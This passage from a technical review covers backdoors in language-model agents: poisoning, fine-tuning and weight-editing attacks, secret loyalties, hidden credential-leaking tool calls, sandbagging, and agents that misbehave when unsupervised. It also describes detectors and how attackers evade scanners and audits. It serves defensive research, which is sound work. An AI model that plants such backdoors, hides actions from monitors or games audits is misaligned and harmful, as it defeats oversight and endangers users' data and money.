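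Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This matters for insider threats because developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, and an attacker could join or recruit one.

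Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, though, and the experiment did not involve an agent. Souly and colleagues did not go on to train their pretrained models to be assistants. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned text can affect a working agent. They trained three Qwen3 models on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. This later training consisted of fine-tuning on good answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The hidden behaviour was to run a command that downloads and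 runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some were mock conversations in which an assistant answers the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. The prose worked far better. For one trigger, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. The researchers suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but leaves a false belief uncorrected.

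One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's own computers would supply. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

| Parameters | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

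These figures are for the prose documents after all the later training. A prompt counts as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, so the 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate of about 8% per attempt, though the average may be much higher. The measure suits an attacker who gets many attempts, but it makes the result look stronger when compared with studies that count single attempts. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests.

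Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents in their main runs. In a single run with 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. The figure of 250 documents for a gibberish backdoor is therefore a poor guide to how many a dependable agent backdoor needs. Half a million documents is a lot for an outsider to get past a developer's filters, but an employee who assembles the training data could add them after the filtering.

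### Fine-tuning a finished model

Planting a backdoor through fine-tuning takes far less material. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), one of the first studies of backdoors in agents, fine-tuned three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, using no more than 500 poisoned examples. When triggered, an agent managing a computer downloaded and ran a malicious program, a web-browsing agent clicked an invisible button, and a shopping agent bought the attacker's product. The attacks succeeded 85% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present, and the agents never took the harmful action without it.

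Half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. When the researchers cut this to 20% with one of their two fine-tuning methods, the attack's success rate stayed above 90% for web browsing but was only 35% for managing a computer. They acknowledge that planting the backdoor requires very high permissions, so they assume that victims download a model the attacker has released. That assumption is unnecessary when the attacker is the manufacturer's engineer, who already has the permissions.

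Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, worked out where in an agent's run the trigger and the harm can occur. At each step $i$, the model produces a thought and an action, together written $ta_i$, and the environment returns an observation $o_i$:

$$ta_i \sim \pi_{\theta}(ta_i \mid q,\; ta_{<i},\; o_{<i})$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $ta_{<i}$ and $o_{<i}$ are everything that happened in earlier steps, and $\pi_{\theta}$ is the model's probability distribution over what to do next. Fine-tuning on poisoned runs raises the product of these probabilities across all steps, so the attacker can change any step, not only the last.

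For the payment agent, the trigger could be in the clerk's request or in an invoice that the agent opens during the task. Yang and colleagues also describe a backdoor that leaves the final result correct. The agent might pay the mill the right amount but look up the mill's details through a service that the attacker runs, and a clerk who checked only the payment would not notice. The trigger can also be a common phrase, so ordinary users set off the backdoor unknowingly and the insider needs no accomplice.

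Several later attacks steal data. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, fine-tuned agents so that the meaning of a conversation, rather than a fixed phrase, triggers the backdoor. Once triggered, the agent fetches the user's stored context from memory and sends it out in what looks like a search request. The attacker's replies can then steer the rest of the conversation and draw out more data. Another attack, SilentCall, activates once the system date reaches a chosen year. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the agent then makes a credential-leaking call alongside the legitimate one in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentions it in its visible reply. A monitor that watches tool calls can catch it.

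A hidden tool call has to be valid in the harness that runs the model, or the harness will reject it. *Kerkoporta* (2026), which concerns coding agents, treats this as a constraint on the attacker because victims may use different harnesses. An engineer inside the company knows which harness it uses.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Companies often train a model further after downloading it, but this may not remove a hidden backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), the classic study of this problem, some backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, add that the adversarial training may have taught models to recognise their triggers better. Souly and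 colleagues note that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were more likely to persist in large models.

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BadAgent's success rate also barely fell after further training on clean data. One likely reason is that clean examples seldom contain the trigger, so training on them does little to directly change how the model responds to it. This training still changes weights that the backdoor uses, which may be why Souly and colleagues saw the backdoor behavior fade in their work.

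Huang and colleagues tried a more deliberate form of cleaning on Qwen3-8B. The defender, who does not know the original trigger, installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the original backdoor. Before the cleaning, the original backdoors worked almost every time, making the model take actions such as transferring money or changing a password in a simulated bank.

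Across 115 runs, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, while 15% survived intact and 10% in part. In the remaining 19%, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. Unlearning the second backdoor then cut the surviving originals' success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with one version of the unlearning step, and in 14 of 18 with another.

An attacker can make a model harder to clean by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four backdoors, installing another erased only about 36% of them, although the unlearning step still cleared 19 of 21. Even after the model's behaviour returned to normal, its internal activity showed traces of the original trigger.

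These results are fairly encouraging for defenders, but the backdoors were not designed to survive further training. Huang and colleagues cite other work that makes a backdoor durable by aligning its weight changes with those of ordinary training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies whether backdoors in software-engineering agents persist when a developer fine-tunes the model on clean examples and then applies reinforcement learning.

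### Changing a chosen part of the model

Fine-tuning usually changes parameters across much of a model, but an attacker who edits the parameters directly can change one component and leave the others untouched. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which backdoors inserted by direct editing could survive later fine-tuning.

*BadEngram* targets a component that some new open-weight models use to store knowledge cheaply. It contains large tables of learned values. The last few tokens of the text determine which rows the model looks up, and a gate controls how much those rows influence the answer. In a simplified form:

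$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h_t)^{\top}\,\text{norm}(W_k e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad v_t = \alpha_t W_o e_t$$

In these formulas, $e_t$ holds the values retrieved at token $t$, $h_t$ is the model's internal state at that token, and $d$ is the length of that state. The function $\sigma$ gives a number between 0 and 1, so $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the retrieved information passes through. $W_k$ and $W_o$ are learned matrices used to read the tables, and $v_t$ is the component's output to the rest of the model.

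The same words always retrieve the same rows, which makes the component a convenient place for a trigger. The attacker still uses training to find the new values, but lets it change only this component. The training examples come in pairs that differ only in the trigger, and the training minimises a loss of this form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_3 D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{old}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{new}}) + \text{penalty on large changes}$$

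The first term falls as the model gives the attacker's answer to inputs with the trigger, and the second falls as it gives the right answer to inputs without the trigger. The third measures how far the altered model's predictions on trigger-free inputs have moved from the original model's. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_3$ set how much each term counts.

The attacker in *BadEngram* has the full files of an open-weight model and can change the memory component, but not the other parameters, the code or the original training. The study assumes that the victim's machine will load the altered file. An engineer who prepares the company's model files may be able to arrange this.

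The researchers first used a toy model with 14.2 million parameters that chooses among five tools. It picked the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time with the trigger and 0.1% of the time without it. Restoring the original retrieved values cut the success rate to 0.15%, and closing the gate on the trigger cut it to 0.32%, so the behaviour depended on the memory component. The attack also worked 90.3% of the time when the researchers changed only the parameters that read the tables.

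The researchers used that second approach on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion parameters released in August 2026. They changed 0.019% of the parameters and none of the tables, so an owner who compared only the tables with the originals would have found no difference. The hidden behaviour was to answer harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. To test whether the backdoor stayed dormant, they measured the rate of harmful answers without the trigger. They trained a separate copy of the model for each of two standard sets of harmful requests.

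| Model and input | HarmBench, 115 requests | AdvBench, 50 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model behaved as well as the original. It gave no harmful answers out of 50, but with so small a sample, the true rate could still be a few percent. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the altered model got 84 right and the original 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A similar component that the researchers attached to an older DeepSeek model stayed dormant much less reliably. That model gave harmful answers 79.5% of the time with the trigger and 23.9% of the time without it.

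The experiment on the large model tested only the text it writes, so it doesn't show whether such a small change could produce a reliable hidden tool call in a model of that size. The researchers' own file check compares a model with a list signed by its publisher. It rejected the altered Qwen model, but it would accept a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed the list.

### What inside access adds

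The success rates don't show which route is best for an attacker, because the studies count different behaviours.

| Study | What the attacker changes | Hidden behaviour | With trigger | Without trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | Gibberish | Worked at all four sizes | Normal text |
| Hu and colleagues | About 500,000 documents | Running the attacker's program | Up to 92.7%, in at least one of 32 attempts | At most 0.06% |
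| Wang and colleagues | Up to 500 fine-tuning examples | A harmful action | 85–100% | 0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples | A harmful tool call | About 100% | 0% |
| *BadEngram* | 0.019% of the parameters | Answering harmful requests | 47.8% and 64.0% | 0.9% and 0.0% |

An insider can often choose among these routes, and can choose when to act. An outsider's poisoned web text has to survive every later stage of training, but a backdoor planted by the engineer who does the last round of fine-tuning has little or no further training to survive. This engineer also knows the company's tools and the format in which its agent receives messages, neither of which Hu and colleagues' attacker knew.

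If the engineer can run the company's acceptance tests, they may also be able to try backdoored versions of the model against them and discard any that fail. *BadEngram* used a similar selection process for its toy model, keeping the version with the best combination of attack success, dormancy and ordinary accuracy on a separate set of examples. None of these experiments gave the attacker a real owner's tests, so nobody has measured how much this helps. A company can reduce the advantage by having people outside the training team write and run some of the tests, and by keeping those tests hidden from that team.

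A company might also use a second model to monitor the first, but someone with access to the training systems may be able to tamper with both. The LessWrong post *a research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. The classifier lost so little of its normal strength that red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, could miss the change.

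These advantages come from write access, so a developer who leaves the company loses most of them.

### Secret loyalties

A backdoor with a simple trigger does one thing in one situation. Some researchers worry about broader hidden behaviour, in which a model favours a particular person or organisation and works out for itself how to help. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the beneficiary the principal, and the loyalty secret if nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users. Its examples of principals include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company.

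No sharp line separates the two. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes one scale for the range of situations that activate the behaviour and another for the range of actions the model may take. A rule that sends the mill's large payments to one account is narrow on both. A model that acted on any chance to benefit a certain supplier, whether by approving a doubtful invoice or advising against a competitor, would be broad on both.

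Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they were meant to behave as normal assistants.

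The training set had about 60,000 conversations. Besides the intended cases, it included near misses in which the user did not hold such views or supported a different politician, and in these the model refused. On new conversations, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of the intended cases at every model size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about another politician. The near misses did much to keep the loyalty narrow. When the researchers left them out of the 7-billion-parameter model's training, the two rates rose to 22% and 19%.

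For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence. It did so every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took the full training set and still failed in about three cases out of ten. When an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the activating condition led the conversations, models trained on more diluted data showed the loyalty in only 0–3% of cases.

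Even this was far from a model that pursues someone's interests across many tasks. The models had no tools, and they served the politician only by encouraging users in conversation. Banerjee and Aarne consider basic backdoors already feasible, but say that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker without a specific trigger. They expect this may change soon, and newer models may already have made their judgement outdated.

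*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also mentions a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This apparent favouritism doesn't by itself show that anyone planted it, since a model could pick up such a habit from ordinary training. The case may not meet Forethought's definition, which requires that somebody intentionally caused the loyalty.

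### From poisoned test models to released ones

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew the triggers and could count how often each one worked. Only an attacker and any accomplices would know whether a released model has a trigger, so nobody else can calculate a success rate.

Matsuoka sorts evidence into levels with this difference in mind. The first level is a controlled demonstration, such as an experiment on a model that researchers have poisoned. The second is worrying behaviour in an unmodified model or product, and the third is a confirmed malicious file or real compromise. He warns against reporting a first-level result as evidence that a vendor has poisoned its release. The poisoned Qwen models, for example, are not evidence that the company behind Qwen has done anything wrong.

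The experiments show that a few hundred fine-tuning examples can give a small agent a harmful hidden action. Poisoned text can affect an agent's commands even after clean training, at least in models with up to 4 billion parameters. The altered models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a good score is weak evidence that a released model has no backdoor. The experiments cannot show how many released models contain one. They also cannot show how often an insider would be caught trying to plant one, because the researchers did not have to avoid detection by colleagues reviewing their data or by an employer's logs.

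Suspicious behaviour in a released model can also have an innocent cause. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural" trojans, which are mistaken shortcuts that a model learns from its data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker who finds one may be able to exploit it like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues say that this blurs the distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one, and that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. To tell sabotage from accident, an investigator would need the training data and a record of who changed the weights, and for most released models only the developer has those.

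## Trials of methods for finding backdoors

A company that checks a model for backdoors before using it doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one. Detectors use several methods, which require different kinds of access to the model.

### What each kind of detector needs

| Method | How it works | What the defender needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural testing | Sends the model many requests and looks for odd or harmful replies | The ability to send requests |
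| Trigger reconstruction | Searches for an input that switches the hidden behaviour on | Usually the weights, and a lot of computing |
| Activation probes | Use a simple classifier to read the model's internal activity as it runs | Access to that activity, and contrasting examples to train the classifier |
| Weight analysis | Looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model | The weights, and often other models known to be clean or poisoned |
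| Comparison with a clean copy | Studies how the weights differ from the original's | The weights, and an original that the defender trusts |

Probes have produced some of the best figures. Matsuoka cites work in which probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. Some worked even though their training examples did not include the trigger. But a probe reacts only when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a running agent than for clearing a model before release. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, consider it unrealistic to assume that a tester has prompts that activate the backdoor.

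Recognising a trigger inside the model also doesn't guarantee a way to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch.

If the manufacturer kept the model it originally downloaded, it can easily compare its current model with that clean copy. But the engineer's legitimate fine-tuning also changed the weights, so the comparison will show differences whether or not there is a backdoor.

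Instead of searching for a backdoor, a company can monitor the agent's tool calls, as *SilentCall* (2026) proposes. This requires neither the model's weights nor its training data. For the payment agent, it would mean catching the transfer to the wrong account when the trigger appears.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest of these trials came from TrojAI, a US intelligence programme that the research agency IARPA started in 2020. Its testers built 19,264 models, roughly half of which contained backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe the programme in their final report.

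The programme ran as a series of challenge rounds, each on one kind of task. NIST released some of the models, labelled by whether they contained a backdoor, and research teams used them to develop detectors. The teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on hidden models without a network connection so that the teams could not examine those models themselves. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, which let them tune a detector to the hidden models by trial and error, so NIST kept a third set of models to check for this.

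Each detector gave the probability that a model was poisoned. The original scoring rule penalised confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities, and some avoided extreme values. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned model a higher score than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

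One round used small models that classify Android apps as safe or malicious. While preparing it, the testers tried several existing detectors. The best scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one of the methods used to plant the backdoors. A detector can therefore have a weakness that its overall score doesn't show, and an insider could exploit it by choosing a method the detector is poor at detecting.

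False alarms were a problem throughout, because a badly trained model that consistently mislabels one kind of image looks much like a poisoned one. The testers tried to make their models accurate and robust so that detectors would not simply pick out the badly trained ones, but teams still had to filter out false alarms. A company's own fine-tuned models may well be less carefully trained than NIST's.

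Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when other models were available for comparison. In a large model, a backdoor's traces become statistically insignificant. They attribute this partly to spare capacity, because a network much bigger than its task requires can hold a backdoor in parameters that hardly affect its normal work.

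The programme added language models late. According to the report, the three rounds on large language models together included 194 models, about 1% of the total, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues say that the number of possible text inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest models.

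One of those three rounds tested methods for removing backdoors rather than detecting them. The score was the share of the attack's success that a method eliminated, multiplied by the share of the model's general ability that remained, so a perfect repair would score 1. The best entry in the published results scored 0.52, and an example entry scored 0.45.

Researchers also ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is weak reassurance about large language models, given what the report says about detecting backdoors in them.

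TrojAI's rounds included agents, but these were small programs that learned to move around simulated spaces. In one round, when other objects followed or flanked a simulated vehicle, it drove towards an obstacle it should have avoided. No round tested a language-model agent with memory and tools. The report reviews other people's work on language-model agents, including a study of a backdoored agent that misbehaved only when it inferred that nobody was supervising it, for example because the user had turned off confirmations. Such an agent could pass any test in which it detected supervision. Reese and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of an agent's whole operation, including its internal state and configuration.

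### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples used to poison them. It needs the model's files, but no clean copy, training data or knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different sampling settings, and a poisoned model often reproduces poisoned examples, trigger included.
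2. It looks for strings that recur in the output.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

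Here $x$ is a candidate string and $P$ is a small set of ordinary prompts. The first term is low if the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is low if the candidate makes the output very predictable, and the third is low if the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three terms, and the candidate with the lowest total is the most likely trigger.

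The search can succeed by finding only part of the trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set it off about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It identified 36 of the 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise no alarms in about one in 18 such tests.

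Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared the scanner with two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on four families of models. ICLScan did clearly worse, and its user had to know the hidden behaviour in advance. BAIT did not finish within the time limit on one family. On a Llama model it caught 77% against the new scanner's 83%, a gap of less than one model in 12.

The payment agent's backdoor would be harder to find than any of these because its trigger combines a supplier and an amount, and its output changes with each invoice. The scanner's last step checks for near-identical answers or for security flaws in code, so finding misdirected payments would need a new check. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends using it alongside other defences.

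*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also tested the memorisation idea, using a backdoor triggered by a topic: an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced unprompted was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The texts were only 30 tokens long and the researchers did not run Microsoft's full procedure, so the result is evidence against the memorisation idea for topic triggers but not a test of Microsoft's scanner.

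Qin, Hua and colleagues made the defender's task easier by assuming that the defender knows the harmful action. They tried to work backwards from that action to triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Searching when the feared behaviour is known

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) likewise assume that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. They built about 800 backdoored models from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights but no training data or clean copy of the model.

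In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about the same project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues say they think this knowledge is essential because every model contains countless harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, a model may answer in Spanish when a prompt begins with a request for Spanish. A detector that flagged every such rule would constantly raise false alarms.

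The researchers' simplest method worked best. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens to a set of prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. The researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so these results show how well the method ranks a listed trigger, not how easily a defender would find it. A trigger condition that takes several words to describe would not be on a list of single tokens. Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's refusals without any backdoor.

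Jailbreaks caused problems for the ranking too. In one model trained to label harmful requests as safe after the trigger, 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so first place meant nothing. In another model, the real trigger ranked 345th. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues calculated a ratio for each candidate $c$:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_{\varnothing})}$$

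The quantity $\sigma_1$ measures how tightly the input is coupled to the weights that produce a behaviour such as refusing. The ratio compares its value for a prompt that contains the candidate, $x_c$, with its value for one that doesn't, $x_{\varnothing}$. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism and gives a low ratio, while most jailbreaks give a higher one. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers. But the paper's method section sets the limit at 0.70, so the researchers may have changed it after seeing the results. The 0.80 limit needs to be tested on new models.

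Poisoning also shifted the models' scores on a test of truthfulness by up to 10 percentage points, and Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such a shift as a warning sign. They measured it against a clean model with the same fine-tuning, which the defender in their scenario does not have. The manufacturer could train one, provided the engineer under suspicion doesn't prepare the data.

### Auditing exercises

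Some hidden behaviours have no trigger phrase to reconstruct. Researchers study these with auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a secret objective and another tries to discover it. Lamerton and Roger report that in a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, tools for examining a model's internals could recover some hidden objectives, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

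*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests. It used ten models and one team of searchers, which its authors say was too few to estimate a detection rate. They tried several of the promising techniques only after learning which models were which, so those results are not evidence of blind detection.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human searchers with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success.

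| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

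The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, but they need more control over the prompt than many commercial services allow. Tools that examine the internals helped on some models but not others. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent using the tools sometimes ignored or misread good evidence they produced. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer models may do better with the same tools.

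The way a model was trained to have the behaviour affected the results more than the choice of tool. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations. All 56 models had a behaviour to find, so these rates do not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

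Lamerton and Roger's test of models with a secret loyalty to one politician gives some idea of false accusations. They gave auditors five levels of knowledge and used five techniques for questioning the models. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when they also knew what kind of conversation activated this loyalty. Once they knew the politician's name, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of replies from one model, and most of the other techniques exposed it in 10% or fewer.

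The false alarms came when an automated auditor knew both the name and the condition. It drew out apparently loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main loyal models, but also in 70% of those with the smallest model before any loyalty training. An auditor that knows exactly what to look for can apparently induce the behaviour in a model that was never trained for it. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit with other politicians' names to correct for this, the loyal model stood out on most measures.

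Reading the training data worked much better than questioning the models. Another language model rated how concerning samples of the data were. It picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up a small fraction of the data, though less precisely as the fraction fell. A company can do this with its own fine-tuning data, but Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may delete the poisoned examples after training. The engineer could also hand over a clean dataset and train on a different one. To prevent this, the company could have someone else rerun the training on the reviewed data and use the resulting model.

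### When the planter knows the detector

Most of these trials used backdoors that were not designed to evade the detector. An engineer who can run the company's scanner or acceptance tests could keep only the versions of a backdoored model that pass.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a detector that calculates a statistic from a model's weights alone and ranks the whole vocabulary by it. On two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then acted as an attacker who knows the statistic, and planted two backdoors while training the model to keep it low. The detector found neither, although both still worked every time and did not reduce the model's accuracy.

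Khilar replies that the evidence remains in the weights. In all eight models trained to evade the detector, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the detector examines, and lost that rank only when the detector combined the results. This might lead to a better detector, but for now a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which place to rely on. The attacker could presumably train against the improved version too.

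Hughes and colleagues tried a more general disguise by training the poisoned model to match the original's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Backdoors that made a model's answers negative mostly survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the trigger worked about 68% of the time. Backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests mostly failed, with success falling from about 39% to 9%, and one 8-billion-parameter model lost around half its general ability. The disguise also roughly doubled the computing needed. Hughes and colleagues measured whether the backdoors survived the disguise, but not whether it hid them from detectors.

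Sheshadri and colleagues made detection harder by training their models not to confess. The stronger form of this training largely eliminated the advantage of their best tools on models that had learned from example conversations.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near misses, which would weaken their scanner's ability to work from partial triggers. They did not test this, but Lamerton and Roger's models had similar training and rarely responded to near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept the lack of a formal guarantee in exchange for a method that needs little enough compute to run on large numbers of models. That trade is sensible for screening a public repository, where most attackers may never have tried the scanner, but less suitable for checking the work of an engineer who has tried it.

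Besides hiding the scanner from the training team, a company could add a second scanner of a different kind, because a model that evades one may not evade the other. Neither measure protects against a backdoor that no practical test can detect, and there are proofs that such backdoors can exist.

### What an alarm or a clean scan is worth

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. As an illustration, suppose that a detector catches 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and that 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned. These are invented figures, and nobody knows the real share. Among 100,000 models, 100 are poisoned and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are right is:

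$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

An alarm should therefore lead to further investigation, not an accusation against whoever trained the model. If a second detector with the same error rates also raised an alarm, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, the chance that the model was poisoned would rise to about 90%. But the mistakes may well be related, because a shortcut that a model learned by accident can resemble a backdoor and set off both detectors.

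The 1% false-alarm rate is also optimistic given the evidence so far. A tester would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, and Microsoft's scanner was tested on 13.

The value of a clean scan depends just as much on how likely a backdoor seemed before the scan. In this illustration, the manufacturer has reason to suspect its engineer and puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 10. The last row assumes the engineer has trained the model to evade the detector, which then flags it no more often than it flags a clean model.

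| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | Poisoned models caught | Chance after an alarm | Chance after a clean scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 9% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 10% | 10% |

A clean scan makes a backdoor much less likely in the first two rows but does not change the likelihood in the last row, although the report would look exactly the same.

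A clean result also applies only to the triggers and behaviours that the detector can recognise. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) combines weight comparison, trigger search, activation probes and output checks in one procedure, but recommends it only for deciding which models to examine more closely, not for certifying a model as clean.

The result also covers only the file that was scanned. A server administrator could later replace that file, and the payment agent would then run an unscanned model.

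## Demonstrations of tampering through configuration

An agent's configuration is the text and settings around the model, which the harness loads every time the agent starts. The model gives much of this configuration more authority than it gives an email or an invoice. One edit can therefore affect every later session. The edit leaves the weights and the memory store unchanged, so hashes and scans that cover only those parts still pass. A hidden rule in the configuration is one of the harness-level implants that Matsuoka distinguishes from weight backdoors.

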